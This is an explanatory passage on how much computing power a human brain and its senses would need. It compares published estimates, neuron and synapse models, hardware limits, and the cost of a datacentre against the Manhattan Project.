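# How Much Computing Power a Human Brain and Its Senses Need, and Whether a Datacentre Could Supply It

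## What is being estimated, and in what units

An estimate of the brain's computing power is the number of elementary calculations per second a machine would have to perform to do what a human brain and its senses do. The usual unit is the floating-point operation per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, a multiplication or a similar step on a pair of numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann published a figure for the brain in 1958, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used theirs to forecast when computers would catch up with people. The practical question today is whether such a machine would fit in a single datacentre or would take a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

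*Brain performance in FLOPS*, compiled by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s (10¹² is a million million). A computer running at the lowest figure would need more than 300 million years to work through one second of thought if the highest figure were right. AI Impacts has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015 and doubts some of the numbers it reproduces, so the range is better read as a record of what people have published than as a range of plausible values. The fullest review of the evidence is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts.

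### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branches, the dendrites, collect input from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries its output away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon to the synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another. A spike arriving there can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the receiving cell's voltage towards or away from its own threshold. Modellers often represent the expected size of that push with one number per synapse, the synaptic weight. Weights change with past activity in the neurons on both sides of the synapse. This change, called plasticity, underlies learning and memory.

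Neurons also signal in other ways, including through electrical junctions between cells and chemicals that diffuse through the tissue. The brain's roughly 85 billion non-neuronal cells may also take part in signalling.

The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, which had a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculates from these figures a 95 per cent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the male average. Another group used the same technique on five elderly women, and its data give 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no convincing explanation for the difference. It hardly matters for estimating compute, because the full range of 61 to 99 billion spans only a factor of 1.6, while other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten. According to the review *The uniqueness of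 the human brain*, about 16 billion of the neurons, or 19 per cent, are in the cerebral cortex, though individuals vary by 100 per cent or more.

Synapses are harder to count. They are a few hundred nanometres across, so only an electron microscope shows them, and they start to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith found put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron and the total at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

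The estimate also depends on how often neurons fire. A neuron can exceed 100 spikes per second, and several older estimates of brain compute took about that rate as the average. Recordings from living brains usually give between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even these rates may be too high, because standard recording methods tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them. Energy use provides an independent check, because each spike uses energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the average for the cortex at 0.16. Carlsmith gives the energy argument the most weight and uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, whereas the experts he spoke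 to tended to use 1 to 10.

The whole organ runs on about 20 watts. A datacentre drawing one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

### Three targets

"Reproducing the essential function of the brain" can mean at least three things, and they call for different amounts of computing.

The most demanding goal is to emulate a particular person's brain. An emulation reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the term from computing, where an emulator runs another machine's software by imitating that machine's processor and memory but not the underlying electronics. They require an emulation of an individual to keep most of that person's memories and skills. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, contrast this with a language model trained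 on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that is missing from the diary, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

A looser target is a generic human brain, with the behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species but no particular person's memories. Much of the work on large brain models aims at something looser still, a simulation, which means any computer model of neural activity, whether or not it behaves like the animal. A generic model mainly saves storage. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. He did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the wiring whenever it was needed, and one second of activity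 took 50 days to simulate. This method works if any plausible wiring will do, but not for simulating a particular person, whose memories presumably lie in their actual wiring.

Matching the brain means performing the tasks a human brain performs, by any method. Carlsmith's examples include writing code within an hour to solve a complex software problem, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week as well as an average peer reviewer. Only inputs and outputs count, so consciousness and personal identity are irrelevant. A working emulation of a competent person would also pass this test, so matching the brain cannot need more computing power than emulating it, and may need far less.

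The smallest amount of computing power that could do the brain's tasks is hard to learn from the brain itself. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, but not the smallest number needed. Estimates of this kind likewise give an amount of computing power that would be enough, assuming someone has the right software. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. If so, we could also learn something about the minimum from brain data, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

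The senses require additional computation, and its importance depends on the target. An emulated person needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a simulated environment convincing to every sense would take several hundred teraFLOP/s (one teraFLOP/s is 10¹² FLOP/s), and a body with some 600 muscles about a hundred more. They regard this as a minuscule fraction of the total, which is fair for emulations that need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more, but it would be a large share if the total were about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Much of this computation generates artificial light and sound, which a machine with cameras and microphones doesn't need because it senses the real world. The retina's processing, however, is neural work, so an estimate for the brain and senses together has to include it.

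### Running a system and producing it

These estimates cover running compute, the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system, and exclude the compute needed to produce it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Training takes so much more because it involves running the system over and over while adjusting it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about 5 million games against itself during training.

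Training compute is a total number of operations, so a smaller machine can supply it by running for longer. Running compute is a number of operations per second, and a machine that falls short of it simulates the brain slower than real time. This slowdown is usually measured by the real-time factor, which is computer time divided by simulated biological time. Izhikevich's simulation had a real-time factor above 4 million.

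An emulation of a particular person might need little training, but it needs a scan of that person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of one human brain, fine enough to show its synapses, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes). Somebody then has to turn those images into a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, before the emulation can run.

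### What a computer needs besides speed

A V100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind widely used for AI, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both figures are from 2020. FLOP/s leaves out several factors that can determine whether a machine is big enough.

Numerical precision is the number of bits (binary digits) the computer uses for each number. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, and 32 bits, the usual standard, can represent about 4 billion. Brains seem to need only a few bits. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the strength of a synapse takes at least 4.7 bits to represent, or about 26 distinguishable levels. He guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate. Chips generally do more operations per second at lower precision, so one processor can have several FLOP/s ratings, and comparing ratings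 for different precisions can give a result that is wrong by a large factor.

Memory capacity is how much data the machine can hold ready for use. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single current GPU can do the arithmetic fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes four to seven GPUs.

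Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a processor and its memory. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each synapse's weight is stored in one byte (eight bits), a program that reads every weight once per millisecond has to move 10¹⁷ bytes per second. If the program instead reads a weight only when a spike reaches that synapse, at an average of one spike per second, it has to move 10¹⁴ bytes per second for the same brain, a thousandth as much.

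The interconnect is the network that carries data between processors. If a neuron on one chip has synapses on a thousand others, its spikes have to reach all of them in time. In 2007 a team simulating 8 million simple neurons on 4,096 processors reduced the real-time factor to 10, partly by combining all the spikes going from one part of the machine to another into a single message.

Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory capacity and interconnect the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, ahead of raw processing. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that the machine has enough memory and communication to keep all its arithmetic units busy, and he warns that his FLOP/s figures don't directly show which actual computers would be sufficient.

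### One datacentre or a Manhattan Project

Datacentre scale means what one operator can build and power at one site, which in 2026 is up to roughly one gigawatt. Manhattan-project scale means a state-directed programme that takes a noticeable share of a nation's output and skilled labour. The second definition is useful only with numbers, and the historical figures depend on how they are converted.

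Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the project's cost up to the end of 1945 as $1.89 billion in the money of the time. More than four-fifths of that went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went on the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. Because most of the spending was on heavy industrial plant, the project is a closer parallel to buying computing hardware than its reputation as a feat of physics suggests.

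Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the Manhattan Project's cost through 1946 at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million. Brookings gives almost the same figure, $21.6 billion, but in 1996 dollars. Prices rose between 1996 and 2008, so the choice of price index clearly affects the result. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history from the Veterans Breakfast Club, gives $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money.

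Scaling the project's cost by its share of national output gives a much bigger number. Stine estimates that in its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product and 1 per cent of federal spending. US output now exceeds $30 trillion a year, so the same share of one year's output would be more than $120 billion. The Apollo moon programme also peaked at 0.4 per cent of output but cost over four times as much in constant dollars, because the economy had grown and the programme lasted longer.

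Sandberg and Bostrom used "Manhattan project" for a much smaller budget of $1 billion, less than a hundredth of 0.4 per cent of today's output. A machine costing $60 billion would exceed the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost but fall well short of the same share of today's output. The output share is a better guide to what a country can do if it decides to, while the dollar figure is more useful for judging what a rich company can do without anyone else's approval.

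The project also required labour as well as money. It directly employed over 125,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers, and according to Statista, more than half a million people worked on it at some point.

### Why the estimates lie so far apart

The estimates differ partly because people are estimating different things. Eric Drexler estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He compared AI systems with the brain functions they resemble and concluded that less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s covers the brain's basic capacity. Estimates for emulation rise with the level of detail, as Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for a human brain running in real time show.

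| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Voltages and ion currents in separate parts of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| The above, with concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

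The last row lies far outside the range AI Impacts gives, and few people think a brain model would need it. In an informal poll at a workshop that Sandberg and Bostrom held in Oxford in 2007, the consensus fell between individual spikes and small molecules, a range that still spans a factor of ten million, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample. The table's entries are also rough. Carlsmith points out that the method used for the other rows would give 10¹⁹ for spiking neurons, which is not the figure listed.

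The estimates reflect a disagreement about the burden of proof. Carlsmith noticed that some of his experts started from simple neuron models that have had some success and wanted strong reasons to add anything, while others started from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and wanted strong reasons to leave anything out. Neuroscience does not yet have the evidence to settle this, so the estimates depend a good deal on which starting point is chosen.

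Carlsmith's report uses four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up from there. The limit method gets an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed by combining the brain's energy budget with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy used to erase a bit of information. The communication method uses how much information the brain moves as evidence of how much it computes. The report covers this last method only briefly.

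He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stresses that these are the judgements of someone trained in philosophy. He made no rigorous attempt to get a representative panel of experts, and suspects that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

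## Estimates from counting neurons and synapses

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its parts and multiply by the work a computer would have to do for each one. The calculation usually has a term for synapses and a term for neurons:

FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × operations per synaptic event) + (neurons × operations per update × updates per second)

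"Spikes per second" is the average rate of a single neuron, and a synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. In the simplest model, an event takes one addition, because the program only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's input. The second term covers the computation at regular intervals, when the program uses that input to recalculate the neuron's voltage and checks whether it has reached the threshold for a spike.

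A brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. But a synapse of this simple kind has to be updated only when a spike arrives, while a neuron's voltage changes all the time, so either the synapses or the neurons can account for more of the computation.

### A low and a high answer

Here is the formula worked through twice, with inputs near the low and high ends of what people defend for fairly simple models.

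| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 10 |
| Operations per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| Synapse term (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Operations per neuron update | 1 | 120 |
| Updates per second | 100 | 10,000 |
| Neuron term (FLOP/s) | 8.6 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The low column represents each neuron only by its average level of activity, which the program updates 100 times a second. The high column uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium ions cross the neuron's membrane during a spike. According to a count Izhikevich published in 2004, these equations take about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond of activity, or 120 per 0.1-millisecond step.

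The two totals differ by a factor of almost 60,000. Raising one input at a time from the low column multiplies the total by about 6 for ten times as many synapses, by 54 for either a spike rate of 10 or 100 operations per event, and by about 5,500 for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. The inputs rank differently when they are lowered one at a time from the high column. Returning to the low column's neuron model reduces the total by only 9 per cent, because synaptic events account for most of it, whereas a hundredfold cut in either the spike rate or the operations per event reduces it about tenfold.

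Biologists can measure synapse numbers and spike rates, and better measurements should narrow the estimates of both. But the computing estimate depends most on which model of a neuron or synapse the programmer picks, because the model determines the number of operations, which has no natural upper limit. Using 1,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron, for example, would raise the total to 10²⁰ FLOP/s without changing the number of neurons, synapses or spikes.

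### What the operations pay for

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the spiking neuron model that needs the least computation. It is a point neuron, which means it has no branches, and its whole state is one voltage. Incoming current raises the voltage, which constantly leaks back towards its resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating one such neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well above the low total in the table.

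Izhikevich's model has a second variable, which tracks the neuron's recovery after a spike. It can reproduce bursts and other firing patterns that the leaky model misses. A coarse version takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond, but an accurate one can take hundreds or thousands. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, but they reproduce the shape of the spike as well as its timing.

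A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into electrically coupled pieces, each with its own voltage, so that a branch can respond to its own inputs before the cell body does. The computing power needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of pieces. Some models have thousands, though Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are enough in many situations.

Synapse models vary in the same way. A fixed weight that affects the receiving neuron instantly takes one operation, but the effect of a real synapse rises and fades over time, and modelling this takes more operations. Synapses also get weaker or stronger for up to a few seconds when several spikes arrive close together. The Tsodyks–Markram model reproduces this short-term plasticity by giving each synapse a stock of resources that shrinks with every spike and then recovers.

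Carlsmith's mechanistic method is a count of this kind. He estimates how many spikes reach synapses each second, how many operations each of these synaptic events needs, and how many operations it takes to decide when a neuron fires. With his 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s therefore corresponds to 1 to 100 operations per event.

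One operation per synaptic event is only enough to apply a fixed weight, whereas a hundred would also allow for an effect that fades over time, short-term plasticity and some learning. In a standard learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if they fire in the opposite order. A program can apply this rule as spikes arrive, with a few extra operations each time, so learning raises the number of operations per event and doesn't need a separate term in the estimate. Rules that take account of bursts, or of calcium flowing into the synapse, take more operations. Changes that unfold over hours or days may involve complicated chemistry, but a program could update them so rarely that they would add little arithmetic.

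The estimate must also include the computation for the neurons themselves. The top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is just about enough to model every neuron as a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. The bottom, 10¹³ FLOP/s, is too low even for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that the program updates every millisecond. An estimate that low therefore needs a less computationally demanding way of deciding when neurons fire, such as the average activity levels in the low column above.

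Carlsmith finds the range plausible partly because several of the experts he consulted were sympathetic to it, though others were more sceptical. He thinks the reasons to favour a lower number are stronger than the reasons to favour a higher one. For the type of brain model he considers best supported, his median estimate is around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, enough for ten operations at each of 10¹⁴ events per second. These estimates are of what a computer would need to do in the brain's place, so they don't assume that the brain itself does anything resembling floating-point arithmetic.

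### High spike rates in older counts

Sandberg and Bostrom list Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, which assumes 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil later estimated about 10¹⁶ for a machine functionally equivalent to the brain and about 10¹⁹ for simulating every synaptic event.

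The figures differ because they are estimates for different tasks. A functionally equivalent machine only has to do the same job as each region of the brain, so it can ignore most of what happens inside a neuron. A simulation of every synaptic event has to calculate how the inputs to a neuron interact. If we treat the 200 calculations per second as 200 events, the higher figure includes 500 calculations per event, compared with one in the 1999 count.

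Recordings and energy budgets now support rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which change both figures. At those rates, Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ connections carry only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events per second. Even if each event takes 500 calculations, the total is between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The detailed simulation would then need about as much computing power as he expected the functional equivalent to need.

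Other early authors assumed similarly high firing rates. In 1998 Bostrom assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron and 100 spikes per second, counted each signal as five bits, and got 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 2005 Dix assumed ten billion neurons with 10,000 synaptic operations each, repeated 100 times a second, and got 10¹⁶. These results are close, but they don't independently confirm one another because they come from nearly the same multiplication. If 100 spikes per second is a hundred times too high, they are all too high by that factor.

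The same arithmetic can produce much larger numbers when applied to smaller parts. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued that the brain's computing elements might be its individual protein molecules, perhaps 10¹⁷ of them, which led to an estimate of 10²³ FLOP/s. The top of AI Impacts' range, 10²⁸, comes from Jack Tuszynski, who counted the units of microtubules as bits that switch within nanoseconds. Microtubules are protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Even if the multiplication is correct in both cases, whether to accept the results depends on whether those parts do any computing that matters.

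### From groups of neurons to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom repeated the count with smaller and smaller parts to get figures for different levels of detail. The table shows their inputs for a human brain running in real time. Each level includes everything in the levels above it.

| Level | What it adds | Items to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
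|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons and changing synapses | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages, ion channels and currents in parts of each neuron | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules, including neurotransmitters | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
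| 7 | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10²¹ states and places | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Movements of single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* gives no FLOP/s figure for level 1, which represents the brain as a set of information-processing modules, level 2, which represents it as connected regions, or level 11, which covers quantum effects.

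The consensus at their workshop was for levels 4 to 6. John Fiala, who proposed the scheme, thought level 4 was the coarsest that could capture what is specific to one person's brain. He expected that level 6 or finer would be needed to include everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computing. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, but that most of the work could move to level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. If so, the first emulation could need a billion times as much computing power as later ones.

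The step from level 4 (spiking neurons) to level 5 (a detailed electrical model) is the most important for anyone planning a machine. The number of items stays at 10¹⁵, since a neuron has about as many compartments in this scheme as it has synapses, but each item takes 10³ operations instead of 10 and has to be updated ten times as often. Memory hardly changes, going from eight bytes per connection at level 4 (four for where it leads and four for its current state) to ten bytes per compartment at level 5 (ten variables of one byte each). A machine with enough memory for level 4 might therefore have nearly enough for level 5, but still be thousands of times too slow.

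Level 6 requires compartments a tenth of the size and tracks the concentrations of a hundred substances in each. The next few levels track more proteins, then the states they can be in, then their positions, which multiplies the number of items further. At level 10, the short time step adds the most computation, because following single molecules takes 10¹⁵ steps for each second of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this unrealistic even for one neuron. They expect such simulations, which typically cover less than a microsecond, to be useful mainly for working out how ion channels behave, so that simpler models can include the result.

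Sandberg and Bostrom use the same figure of 10³ operations per item for electrical compartments, concentrations and molecules, so it is clearly a placeholder. They call the estimates "quite debatable" and say that exact figures are unnecessary because a tenfold error shifts their forecast by only about five years. That is reasonable for guessing a date, but for someone buying the machine, the same error would make the estimated cost wrong by a factor of ten.

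Some of the entries also contain mistakes. Sandberg and Bostrom list a separate estimate of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a model with 10¹⁵ Hodgkin–Huxley compartments at 1,200 operations each. But 1,200 operations simulate only one millisecond of activity, so the total should be 1.2 × 10²¹. Their Level 5 figure of 10²² FLOP/s may be too high, because 10³ operations per compartment per millisecond comes to 10²¹ for 10¹⁵ compartments. With both corrections, the two estimates almost agree.

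The storage figure for the separate estimate has a larger error. Storing 14 one-byte values per compartment comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, but the printed figure is 1.12 × 10²⁸. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the printed figure in 2025 as the top of the range for storage, so a factor of a hundred billion in that range probably comes from a misprint.

### Updating by the clock or by the spike

The computing power a model needs also depends on when the program updates it. In the hardware chapter of their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues compare two ways of timing the updates for two whole-brain models. They estimate the computing power needed by counting the operations in the models' equations, assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

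Their simple model, which they call a lower bound, has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. Their moderately complex model has Tsodyks–Markram synapses with short-term plasticity and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, which they think can probably capture computation in the dendrites. Even the complex model is not an upper bound. Like the simple one, it has no long-term plasticity, so it could not form new memories, and it leaves out non-neuronal cells and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs.

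In their summary, Zanichelli and colleagues give about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory for a human brain, and 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse brain. They don't give separate figures for the two models, but the mouse figures look like the simple model, with every synapse updated at every time step. A mouse brain has about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, so it has about 2.2 × 10¹¹ synapses. If a program updates them all every 0.1 milliseconds, the computing figure allows two to five operations per synapse per update. The memory figure allows four to nine bytes per synapse, enough for one or two 32-bit numbers.

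The human figure of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s follows the same pattern. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, it allows one to ten operations per synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. It also matches the mouse figure scaled up in proportion to synapse count. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a mouse brain has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human one.

The mouse figure is still 50 to 100 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the same report gives for a simplified mouse model. Either a difference in how the programs update their synapses or a difference between the models could explain a gap of that size.

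Event-driven updating, in which the program calculates a synapse's state only when a spike reaches it, saves arithmetic for the same reason that it saves memory bandwidth. A clock-driven program with steps of 0.1 milliseconds updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but if each synapse receives one spike per second, only one of those updates involves a new spike. With 10¹⁴ synapses and four operations per update, the synapses alone require 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. An event-driven program may use ten operations per spike, because it has to account for the time since the last one, but it needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

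Event-driven updating reduces the computation for the whole brain by a smaller factor than for the synapses alone, because the neurons still need regular updates. At four operations per step, 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons need 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is now more than the synapses need. The total falls by a factor of about 900. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that event-driven updating reduces computation by a few orders of magnitude.

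This explains much of the gap between their estimate and Carlsmith's. Their 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is a hundred times the top of his range, although he includes learning and they don't. Both estimates use a similar amount of computation per synaptic update. The main difference is that he counts an update when a spike arrives, while their figure seems to include one at every time step.

Skipping the idle time works because the equations of a simple synapse have an exact solution. After a spike, its effect fades along a known curve, so the program can store the time and size of the last change and calculate the present value when it is next needed. If many synapses on a neuron fade at the same rate, the program can keep one running total for all of them. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no such shortcut because the ion channels and the voltage affect each other, so a program has to solve them step by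 step. Simulating a human brain with five-compartment neurons, at 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s however rarely the neurons fired.

Sandberg and Bostrom seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that clock-driven and event-driven programs are about equally fast, but they were counting different operations. In their formulas, even the clock-driven program processes a synapse only when a spike passes through it, so the comparison is about how often each program updates the neurons. A neuron with 10,000 synapses whose senders each fire once a second receives 10,000 spikes a second, or one every 0.1 milliseconds on average. An event-driven program that updates the neuron at every arrival therefore makes as many updates as a clock-driven program with a 0.1-millisecond time step, and it also has to manage a queue of future spikes. Event-driven updating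 is faster when the synapses have a state of their own that would otherwise need constant updating, or when the neurons receive fewer spikes. For example, a neuron with 1,000 synapses whose senders each fire 0.1 times a second receives only 100 spikes a second.

Few large simulations can take full advantage of event-driven computation. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of spiking neurons, are usually event-driven, and Intel's Hala Point system has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. But most GPU software still lacks event-driven functions, and when connections are dense and spike rates are high, tracking events can take as much computation as it saves. A count of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an event-driven model may therefore be correct but understate the computing power needed to run it on ordinary hardware.

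Schons's rule of thumb in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* is that a digital neuron with its synapses usually needs 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 86 to 8,600 terabytes. The 2025 report, which Schons led, gives a figure for the human brain that is at least ten times higher. His rule may give a lower figure because most finished whole-brain models are of very small animals. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, or about 360 synapses per neuron. Updating 360 synapses 10,000 times a second takes 3.6 million updates per second, which fits his rule, but a human neuron has several times as many synapses and would need proportionally more computation.

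### What a count takes for granted

Anyone who uses the formula must first decide which parts of the brain matter and how much of their behaviour to reproduce, and people disagree about both. Checking the multiplication won't reveal whether those choices were right. For example, an estimate that treats each neuron as a single point is too low if voltage differences between a neuron's branches matter for behaviour. If they don't matter, an estimate that divides each neuron into thousands of compartments is too high.

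According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a simplified model can be right only if the system has scale separation, which means that what happens at a larger scale isn't sensitive to the details at a smaller one. A software emulator can ignore a computer's electronics because computers have this separation. Turbulent fluids don't, so nobody can predict the large swirls exactly without following the small ones. The brain might have such a separation at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry, or at the point where concentrations can replace individual molecules. They think it is less likely to be at the higher level of small columns of neurons. If the brain had no separation at any scale, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

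An estimate from counting also covers only the processes its author includes. Zanichelli and colleagues say full realism might require models with hundreds of compartments per neuron, and they describe anything beyond that as an open research question. The formula can be used with very different assumptions about neuromodulation, and nobody can say how many operations per second neuromodulation needs without a model of how it affects computation. It could need few, since chemicals that act on many neurons at once may need only a few variables per region, or many, if it changes how every synapse behaves from moment to moment.

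Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing the choice directly by building a model of part of the nervous system at the finest resolution possible, then removing detail step by step until the model's behaviour noticeably changes. If the finest model was right, this would show which details coarser models could safely drop. When they wrote in 2008, modellers made such comparisons only occasionally.

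## Evidence on how much biological detail matters

An estimate of how many operations the brain performs depends more on the neuron model than on any measurement, so experimental evidence about how much detail the model needs is important. Much of the disagreement is about dendrites, the neuron's branches. If dendrites do their own calculations before signals reach the cell body, a neuron is more like a small network than a point neuron, which only adds up its inputs.

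### A deep network that imitates one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They used an existing multi-compartment model of a pyramidal cell (the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex) from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, rather than recordings from a living cell. They sent random spikes into the model's synapses and trained networks to predict, from the recent input, whether the model would fire in a given millisecond.

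They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. For the pyramidal cell, they tried many networks before finding one that worked. It was a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the recent history of its input, and it had seven layers with 128 channels each.

The network scored 0.9911 on a measure called AUC, which is the probability that it rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the cell fired than in one when it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. A high AUC is less impressive for rare events, because even a false alarm rate of 0.2 per cent gives two false spikes per second, and many neurons fire less often than that.

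Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, ion channels at excitatory synapses. They pass more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so a synapse has more effect if its neighbours have just been active. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted its spikes equally well.

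Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network needs, and the study's lead author told him the figure looked about right.

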